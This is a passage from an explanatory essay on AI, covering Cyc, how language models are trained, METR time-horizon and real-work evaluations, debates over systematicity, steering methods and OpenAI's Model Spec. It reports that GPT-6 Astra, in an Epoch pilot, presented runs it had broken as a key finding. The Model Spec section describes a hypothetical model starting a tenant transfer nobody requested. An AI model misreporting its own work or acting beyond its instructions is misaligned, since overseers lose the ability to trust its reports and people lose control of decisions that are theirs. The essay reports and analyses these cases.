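At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped doctors find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the sample request "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation on the sac around the heart. The system was meant to return suitable patients and explain why it chose each one. In another project with the clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. Such a chain might also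 predict something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in their records.

The patient-finding project is also the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful outside the tasks its builders had planned. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that Cyc already had 95% of the assertions it used to answer the doctors' queries. MYCIN's rules about meningitis could not have been reused like that. But Lenat did not show that an ordinary medical database with a good search program would have done worse, and Liu argues that every known commercial use of Cyc was the kind of work that firms such as Oracle and IBM also did. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. In 2015 the computer scientist Ernest Davis and even Gary Marcus, later Lenat's co-author, complained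 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

### What users could inspect and change

Cyc showed its users its reasoning in unusual detail. For every answer, it could give each step of the arguments for and against, with the source of every fact and rule, in stilted but readable English. If an answer was wrong, a trained person could find the faulty step and fix it. For example, Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it down. Its staff had told it that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape, and adding that rule would correct the error.

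The hard part was noticing such gaps. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single step of reasoning from Cyc's knowledge could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. No one could review them all, so the people who wrote the rules often learned what was missing when Cyc got something wrong, as XCON's builders had.

Changing Cyc required specialists, whom Cycorp called ontologists. Even a trained ontologist could spend several minutes choosing the right microtheory for a new assertion, and some microtheories were 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Cycorp also found that larger teams generally got less done in total. A query had more than 150 adjustable settings, but the staff eventually found six combinations that worked for almost everything they tested.

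Customers at the Cleveland Clinic could ask new questions without learning CycL, but they depended on Cycorp for most deeper changes. Outsiders could do even less, because Cycorp kept the code of its reasoning programs secret and in 2017 withdrew OpenCyc, a small free version it had released. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed.

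### Why Cyc never learned to read

Perhaps Cyc had too little knowledge. This is hard to rule out because Lenat kept changing his estimate of how much was enough. In 1991 he put the break-even point at 10 million facts. In 2001 he thought a typical person knew about 100 million things. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, he said the pump was 95% primed. By then Cyc had passed the 10 million mark without the promised change, which is some evidence against the theory behind it.

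Slow reasoning was an obstacle for Cyc and led it to depend on many specialised modules, but it does not explain Cyc's failure to read English. A program that took an hour to turn each page into accurate CycL would still have learned a great deal in forty years.

A more direct explanation is that Cyc did not learn from experience and depended on people to write most of its knowledge. Reading could have reduced that dependence, but Cyc needed common sense to understand English, and needed to understand English to acquire common sense at a reasonable cost. Lenat expected that enough hand-written knowledge would let Cyc start learning by reading. Translation from CycL into English was working by about 2000, but translation from English into CycL never became reliable enough for Cyc to learn on its own.

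Cyc's premise that common sense has to be written down by hand may have been wrong. Lenat and Marcus accept that some knowledge, such as what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, may be hard to put into words. The bigger problem for Lenat's plan is that language models learned to handle English from text alone, without hand-written common sense. Lenat and Marcus concede that ChatGPT was better than Cyc at conversation. Liu points out that if understanding English requires a large base of hand-written knowledge, a network trained from scratch should not be able to translate English into CycL. Yet by 2023 Lenat was hoping that language models would do that.

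The failure to learn is the explanation that best fits the record, and the success of language models suggests that writing down knowledge first was not the only way to get a system to learn. The written knowledge may still have value. Ramanathan Guha, a Google engineer who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies have affected most people's lives.

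### Joining Cyc to a language model

In his last defence of Cyc, written with Marcus and published a month before he died, Lenat argued that a trustworthy general AI would need both symbolic and neural methods. They list sixteen abilities such a system should have. It should explain its answers, down to the source of each fact. It should reason by deduction, induction and analogy, and find the best explanation for what it observes. It should handle words like "every" and "some", and statements about what people believe, hope or fear. It should revise its conclusions when it gets new information, weigh arguments for and against, keep contexts apart, and judge realistically what it does and doesn't know. It should understand the person it is dealing with, and follow explicit ethical principles that everyone it affects can inspect. It should also have broad and deep knowledge, and enough speed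 and skill with language and the physical world for the job at hand.

Cyc was built to do several of these things, such as keeping contexts apart, so its good performance on them is unsurprising. But explanation, inspectable principles and the ability to revise beliefs matter to anyone who wants to control an AI system, whatever they think of Cyc. Lenat and Marcus argued that the language models of the time did poorly on most of the list. In their example, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Such examples are evidence about the chatbots of 2023, and later models may not make the same mistakes.

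They suggest five ways of combining the two kinds of system. Cyc could flag a language model's false statements. It could generate millions of obvious truths for the model to train on, since hardly anyone writes down that people believe cats can breathe. The language model could add to Cyc's knowledge by translating English into CycL. Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation and pass them back to the model. It could also search for an explicit argument to support an answer the model reached in some other way.

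Most of these depend on good translation. Before Cyc can check a claim made in English, something has to translate it into CycL, and if the translation is wrong, Cyc will check a different claim. Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, translate into CycL a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in 2022. The translation left out "you" and had the date touching the blue object, though it looked impressive at first glance.

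## Large language models and the broad ability they learn from data

Large language models learn from text, without the hand-written common sense that Lenat thought a program would need first. A language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that starts with no dictionary, grammar or facts and learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The best ones can do a far wider range of tasks than MYCIN, XCON or Cyc. OpenAI's launch page for its model GPT-6 Astra lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building a website and then checking that it works.

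### Learning to predict text

Training begins with a stage called pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score z for how well it would fit next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

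The error, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

Suppose a recipe for four people uses 300 grams of flour, and the next word in the text is the amount for six. The network gives "400" a score of 2, "450" a score of 1 and "600" a score of 0. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The actual next word is "450", so the loss is about 1.4. Training raises the score for "450" in proportion to 0.76 (1 − 0.24) and lowers the scores for "400" and "600" in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09.

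Nobody programmed the network to multiply. It could memorise this one recipe, but its training text contains far more scaled recipes, invoices and timetables than it can memorise, and weights that do something like multiplication lower the loss on all of them. The same applies to common sense. Lenat's team had to work out by hand why Wellington would be saddened by Napoleon's death. A network predicts the sentence about Wellington better if its weights reflect who was alive at the time and how people take bad news. Training can therefore produce skills that nobody programmed, but developers have to run tests to find out which ones.

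### Training on judgements and checks

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as being helpful. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because many web pages do. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is roughly

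1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

which is the same curve that SpamAssassin's neuron uses. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to rewards for what it does. For mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. In one common scheme, the model attempts the same problem several times, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in each successful attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which its reward exceeds the average, and the steps in each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which its reward falls short. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking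 a step or starting again with another method, become more common.

The checker is usually an ordinary symbolic program, so a network that contains no written rules may still owe part of its skill to the rules in the checker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models trained this way should therefore be strongest where a machine can check their work, and evaluations from November 2026 support this.

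### Tasks that take people days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can get before models start to fail. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

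P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

That horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was around seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

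A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a capable person with no background in the project would need for a task, not the time the model works. An experienced member of staff would often need much less time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Increasing task length by the same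 factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

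The kind of task METR uses is a more serious limit. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

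In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons predicted from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. He found that, at 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because the predictions are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and real work is messier than METR's tasks. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job one can hand over to a model.

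### Work that an employer would accept

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In one round of tests (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), the best two models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested.

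Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next round covered six models, two of them newer, and that none met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

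These tasks come from one small organisation, and work that scores 82% can still save a person a lot of time. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Results on paid freelance work are similar and cover a wider range of tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects, from architecture to video, on which human judges rate an AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2.

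### Easy questions, asked more than once

Researchers at Google instead tested models on questions that most people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and for which a wrong answer would look absurd to an ordinary person.

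The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of prompt variants as passed only if the model answered correctly and consistently across the variants and repeated tries. By that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but were not fully reliable. Weaker models fell much further, in one case to 18.6%.

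Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate how models perform on everyday requests. It does show how much can be missed by scoring only a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

How this gap affects users depends on whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a model has an even chance of doing a task correctly and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or 6%. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can get close to 94% by running several attempts and keeping one that passes. A manager who relies on a model to summarise contracts every day, with no time to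 reread them, is closer to 6% because every summary has to be right.

Tries are not independent, so repeating them helps less than the formula implies. METR found that among tasks near the limit of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only with the mixed third. The model may also choose poorly among its attempts, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

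Users who need a model to be right nearly every time can also expect to give it much shorter jobs than its 50% horizon. If β in METR's curve were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. The last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

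### John loves Mary

Long before large language models existed, defenders of symbolic AI argued that neural networks would be undependable in a particular way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It relies on a feature of human thought they called systematicity, which means, for example, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

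A symbol system explains this easily because it builds both thoughts from the same three symbols and the same rule for combining them, so a system that can build one can build the other. A network might represent both thoughts, but it might equally have a unit for one and nothing for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one could build a systematic network, but they argued that nothing about networks as such guarantees systematicity, so networks do not explain why every thinker is systematic. If a designer arranged the network to guarantee it, the network would be a way of running a symbol system, and the explanation would come from the symbols.

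The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can hold structure without holding separate symbols. His method ties each word to its role by multiplication, as in the equation that McCoy and colleagues later fitted to real networks. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved one be (0, 1). Multiplying each name by its role and adding the results gives a grid of four numbers:

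- "John loves Mary": top row 1, 0; bottom row 0, 1.
- "Mary loves John": top row 0, 1; bottom row 1, 0.

The two thoughts have the same parts but different grids. The network finds the lover by reading the first column, which is (1, 0) for John in the first thought and (0, 1) for Mary in the second. In a real network, the vectors are much longer and the numbers are mixed together, so no single unit stands for John.

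In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the parts of such a grid aren't really there, so they can't cause anything, and that a network still doesn't have to use Smolensky's scheme. The first point now looks weak, because McCoy and colleagues changed a language model's behaviour by editing such parts. The second is stronger, because training led those networks to something like Smolensky's scheme but nothing required it to.

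### Learned symbols

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Gary Marcus used the example of a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. Every number it sees during training is even and so ends in 0. When it is then given 1111, the network outputs 1110, whereas people copy the number correctly. Because the last input was always 0 during training, the weights leading from it never changed, and training set the last output to 0 whatever the input. Marcus concluded that such networks learn about the cases they have seen but do not acquire a rule that covers every case.

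Marcus was right about that kind of network. Modern language models avoid this failure partly because their designers made them apply the same weights at every position in the text, so what a model learns about copying in one place carries over to others. He could fairly call that built-in structure.

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that manipulating symbols matters. They said the real dispute was whether designers have to build in this ability or a network can learn it. Two experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, taken together, support the view that a network can learn it. In 2018, networks that had learned "jump" only on its own, along with many other commands such as "walk twice", almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a standard kind of network on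 a long series of small invented languages, and it combined new words about as well as people did. LeCun still doesn't think language models are enough, and has long argued that a system trained mainly on text will miss much of how the physical world works.

On present evidence, LeCun is right that networks can learn to handle symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that nothing guarantees they will. A model that solves one version of an easy question but misses a close variant has the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But they also assumed that people are systematic, and people have gaps too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on short everyday problems, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces it and then turns right. People did badly enough on the causal questions that the researchers tested another 70 people to see whether the errors were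 random. Their answers were moderately consistent across attempts, so some of the errors probably weren't.

### The case against scaling alone

The most recent version of the symbolic objection is aimed at scaling, the idea that larger networks and more data will be enough to reach general intelligence. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling will not be enough. They think general AI probably needs explicit symbolic parts, though these won't be sufficient either. Their evidence is partly about the general properties of neural networks and partly experimental. Valmeekam and colleagues (2022) found that language models could not plan reliably, and two 2025 studies, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple and Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, found that the models struggled to carry out procedures exactly.

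| Claimed limit | Evidence in late 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | METR's 50% horizon rose from about 1 hour to as much as 27 in twenty months | Overtaken |
| Language models cannot plan | They complete software tasks that take skilled people days | Overtaken as a general claim |
| They are not reliable at complex reasoning | They have proved famous conjectures, but fall short in open-ended research | Overtaken where a program can check the answer |
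| They fail on slight variations of familiar problems | The best five drop from 96–98% to 86% when Kelly and colleagues require consistency | Partly right |
| They need very large amounts of data | They still train on far more text than a person ever reads or hears | Stands |
| Nothing guarantees that their output obeys a rule | High scores reduce the number of violations but do not rule them out | Stands |

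The errors also fit the symbolic account less well than they used to. Most of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues recorded were in visual perception, a supposed strength of neural networks. Belle and Marcus, by contrast, argue that language models need a separate logical solver to handle substitution, symmetry and transitivity, which they list as the hallmarks of logical reasoning.

Belle and Marcus have a reasonable defence of their claims that have since been overtaken. They count a language model that writes and runs a computer program as a hybrid, and the agents in METR's tests can do this. On this view, the progress since 2022 came from adding symbolic parts, and so supports their case. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested models without external tools, and the best still got nearly everything right on a single try. That is some evidence against the defence, though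 the questions were easy. Nobody can tell from METR's results how far a network would get on a 27-hour task with no program to run and no checker in its training. The prediction that systems built around language models would soon stall was wrong, but the claim that a network alone would fall short remains open.

Large language models are not guaranteed to follow rules, which matters more to someone who wants to direct a model than to someone who only wants it to be clever. Belle and Marcus point out that adding written rules to the training does not provide this guarantee. A network that is penalised during training whenever its output breaks a rule may still break that rule once training is finished.

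## Customising a language model through prompts, training and written specifications

SpamAssassin's users can edit a score and XCON's programmers could add a rule, but a language model has no such text to edit. To change its behaviour, people have to change its input, its weights or the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

### Four ways to direct a model

Suppose a housing association wants a language model to answer tenants' letters in plain, friendly English. The cheapest method is a prompt. The association writes a paragraph of instructions, perhaps with a few sample replies, and its software puts this text before every letter. This doesn't change the model's weights. The instructions take effect at once, and anyone can read and edit them, but the rest of the input, including the tenant's letter, also affects the reply and can weaken their effect.

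Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as 2,000 good replies from the association's files. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a small correction. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The correction might be the product of two grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. Training the correction takes fewer computing resources, but it affects how the model handles everything it reads, including requests that have nothing to do with tenants.

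A third method, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the network's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs. An engineer feeds the model some friendly letters and some stiff ones, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model writes a reply, the software replaces each activation vector h at that layer with

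h + c·v,

where c sets the strength. The engineer can turn c up, down or back to zero. But v captures every difference between the two groups, so if the friendly letters were also shorter, the replies may get shorter too. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Finally, a developer can write down how its models should behave and train them on that document. People or other models grade answers against the text, and the grades serve as rewards in training. Like fine-tuning, this changes the model's weights, but the developer does it once for everybody. The housing association then works within the limits the developer has set.

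### Which outputs a user can reach

All four methods assume that the model can be made to behave as someone wants. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft. It treats a conversation as a system that starts from some text x₀ and is steered by the user's inputs u. After each turn, a program measures one quality y of the output, such as length or formality.

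The reachable set after t turns is

R(x₀, t) = {y : some sequence of inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ produces y at turn t}.

A language model is controllable on a set of targets if, after some number of turns, every target in the set is reachable from every starting text. Suppose prompts can get a casual, neutral or formal reply from the model after a polite opening, but only a neutral or formal one after an angry opening. The model is then controllable on neutral and formal replies but not on casual ones, which are reachable only from the polite opening.

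Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample them at random. They divide the scale of outputs into N bins and ignore any bin that the sampled prompts reach with a probability below p. If δ is the acceptable risk of missing one of the other bins, the number of samples needed is

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)).

With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. If a bin comes up at least 5% of the time, the chance that all 104 samples miss it is at most 0.95¹⁰⁴, or about 0.0048. With ten such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most ten times that, just under 0.05. The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a small open model and to a commercial one that outsiders can only query.

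That covers a single starting text. To estimate what is reachable from nearly all of them, Cheng and colleagues sample k starting texts and keep only the bins that turn up for every one, where

k ≥ ln(ε·δ_C) / ln(1 − α).

Here α is the share of starting texts that may fail to reach a target, ε is the error the tester will tolerate in the final set, and δ_C is the risk of exceeding that error. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. All 57 reachable sets have to be right, so the risk of error in each must be much smaller than 5%. Setting that risk at 0.1% raises m from 104 to 180 and gives an overall confidence of about 90%. The whole test then takes 57 × 180, or 10,260, conversations, which is manageable for a company but would be tedious for a housing association.

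The same bound can help test whether a model avoids behaviour that people have ruled out. Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins, safe and unsafe. To show with 95% confidence that unsafe outputs occur in fewer than one in 1,000 requests, a tester would need about 3,700 samples with no unsafe outputs. The result would apply only to prompts like those in the sample. An attacker looks for an unusual prompt that produces unsafe output, and random sampling will probably miss it.

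### Small models and simple requests

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a target formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score missed the target, the model received both numbers as feedback, for up to five turns.

Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every point on the formality scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot, for example by going from too formal to too casual, even though they received feedback on exactly how far off they were.

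A model that can reach every target may still miss the one the user asked for. For example, it might produce a formality of 0.3 only when someone asks for 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call the match between request and result "calibration", and it was poor even in the largest language model they tested on formality, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen. Its results were off by about 0.25 on average, while the experiment's tolerance was 0.1 and random formality would have been off by 0.33. Some of that error may come from the scoring network, since formality is partly a matter of opinion.

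Cheng and colleagues tested image generators on counting, which leaves less room for opinion. They asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, and the best generator, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. The generators were worse at controlling where an object appeared, and none could control how strong the colours were. But the language model Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request and short text of an exact length. A model that follows one simple instruction reliably may therefore fail at another that looks no harder, so users have to test which instructions it follows.

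### Steering error, miscalibration and side effects

These experiments measure one quality at a time, but people usually care about several, including some they want left unchanged. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a text as a point in a space with one dimension per quality, each scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose a teacher has a passage that scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The teacher asks a model to make it harder to read, and wants (0.6, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.6), which is only half as much harder as it should be and a good deal more formal. There are three numbers to work out:

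- The steering error is the distance from the output to the target: √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22.
- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change: 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5.
- Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the unrequested movement divided by the total distance the text moved: 0.2 ÷ 0.22 = 0.89.

An orthogonality of 0 means that the model changed only what the teacher asked for, and 1 means that all of the change was a side effect. Two outputs can have the same steering error for different reasons. An output that had moved to (0.38, 0.4), making the passage slightly easier, would also be 0.22 from the target but would have no side effects.

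Chang and colleagues tested how well language models rewrite text. They took 64 passages from news articles, social media, novels and film synopses, and set 32 goals for each, giving 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of four qualities: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The prompts used plain phrases such as "slightly more formal". To avoid confusing the model's mistakes with a judge's, they measured all four qualities with fixed formulas, such as a standard reading-grade score.

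They also chose the goals evenly across the space. Records of real conversations contain many requests for text that is more formal and longer, but few for text that is more formal and shorter. A model that handles only the common combinations could therefore score well on a benchmark built from such records.

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error on a single try, at 0.429, and Llama 3.3 70B was close behind at 0.452. Picking random levels for each quality would give 0.770. Larger models were better at changing a quality by the right amount. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion weights to 70 billion cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved with size. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, which means a text changes about as much in ways the user didn't ask for as in the way they did.

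Some of these side effects follow a pattern. When Llama 3.3 was asked for harder text, with no mention of formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Difficult writing is often formal, and the model seems to link the two. Its error was 0.404 when a request changed both in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. It would therefore tend to do worse when a teacher asks for a demanding but chatty passage than when the teacher asks for a demanding and formal one.

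### Attempts to remove side effects

Better prompts reduced miscalibration more than side effects, which were the more important problem. When Chang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B specific instructions and dropped the warning not to change anything else, miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts reduced side effects a little, but most of the change in the output was still unrequested.

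They then had the model try each request several times and kept the attempt with the lowest steering error. With four tries, the small model beat every larger model given a single try, so it can produce better-targeted text but rarely does. Each further doubling of tries reduced the median error by at most 0.031. The method needs a program that can score every attempt, which most users don't have.

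Chang and colleagues got further with reinforcement learning, which they used to train the same small model on two qualities, reading difficulty and formality. Each request was to change one of the two. The table gives average results on texts the model had not seen.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
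| Best of 128 tries, no extra training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model's low score for side effects is misleading because the model returned the text unchanged for 13% of requests, and unchanged text has no side effects. Training on the full steering error stopped this copying and cut the error by 60%, but slightly increased side effects. Rewarding the model for only one half of the goal made the other half worse.

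Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model became equally good at requests that go with the usual correlation and requests that go against it. The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the usual requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 (lower is better). On the unusual requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The trained model also rewrote much more of each text. The scoring filtered out refusals, garbled output and rewrites unrelated to the source, but did not otherwise check that the meaning had survived.

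These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures probably don't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, and that trend has probably continued. Side effects in newer models are harder to predict, because size made so little difference to them. For the newest models, there is more evidence about how they behave when acting on someone's behalf.

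### A specification that relies on judgement

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The document is mostly prose, and no program could check most of it, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

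OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. OpenAI decides the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits of both. Some principles are fixed. Others are defaults that a user can override by asking, and the weakest defaults also give way when the context suggests that the user would want something else. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives objectivity as an example of a stronger default. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not take a side just because the context suggests that the user would like it to.

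This arrangement lets users customise the model a good deal. An earlier version of the Spec included default guidance on tone and formatting, but OpenAI has retired most of it and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The housing association can therefore have its friendly letters without having to override a default style.

Situations that nobody's instructions cover are harder to handle. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in such situations. Suppose a tenant writes to complain about a noisy neighbour and mentions that the baby's room smells of gas. The association's prompt covers noise but not gas. A model that follows the prompt literally will send a friendly letter about noise, when the tenant needs to be told immediately to leave the building and call the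 emergency line.

The same freedom could let a model decide that the tenant would be happier elsewhere and start a transfer request. OpenAI says the model should point out what a person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. For example, it can tell a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as their decision. Models must also support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut them down.

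The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document solid overall but thinks that many of the new examples are too easy. Several considerations point to the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when the values conflict, which is when judgement matters. This is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgement. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override a formerly fixed principle, that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. A new fixed rule partly makes up for this. Unless explicitly told otherwise, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test.

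XCON followed its rules because the rules were the program. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but it influences a model only through training, so the model may behave differently. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on its values.

### Models that went beyond their instructions

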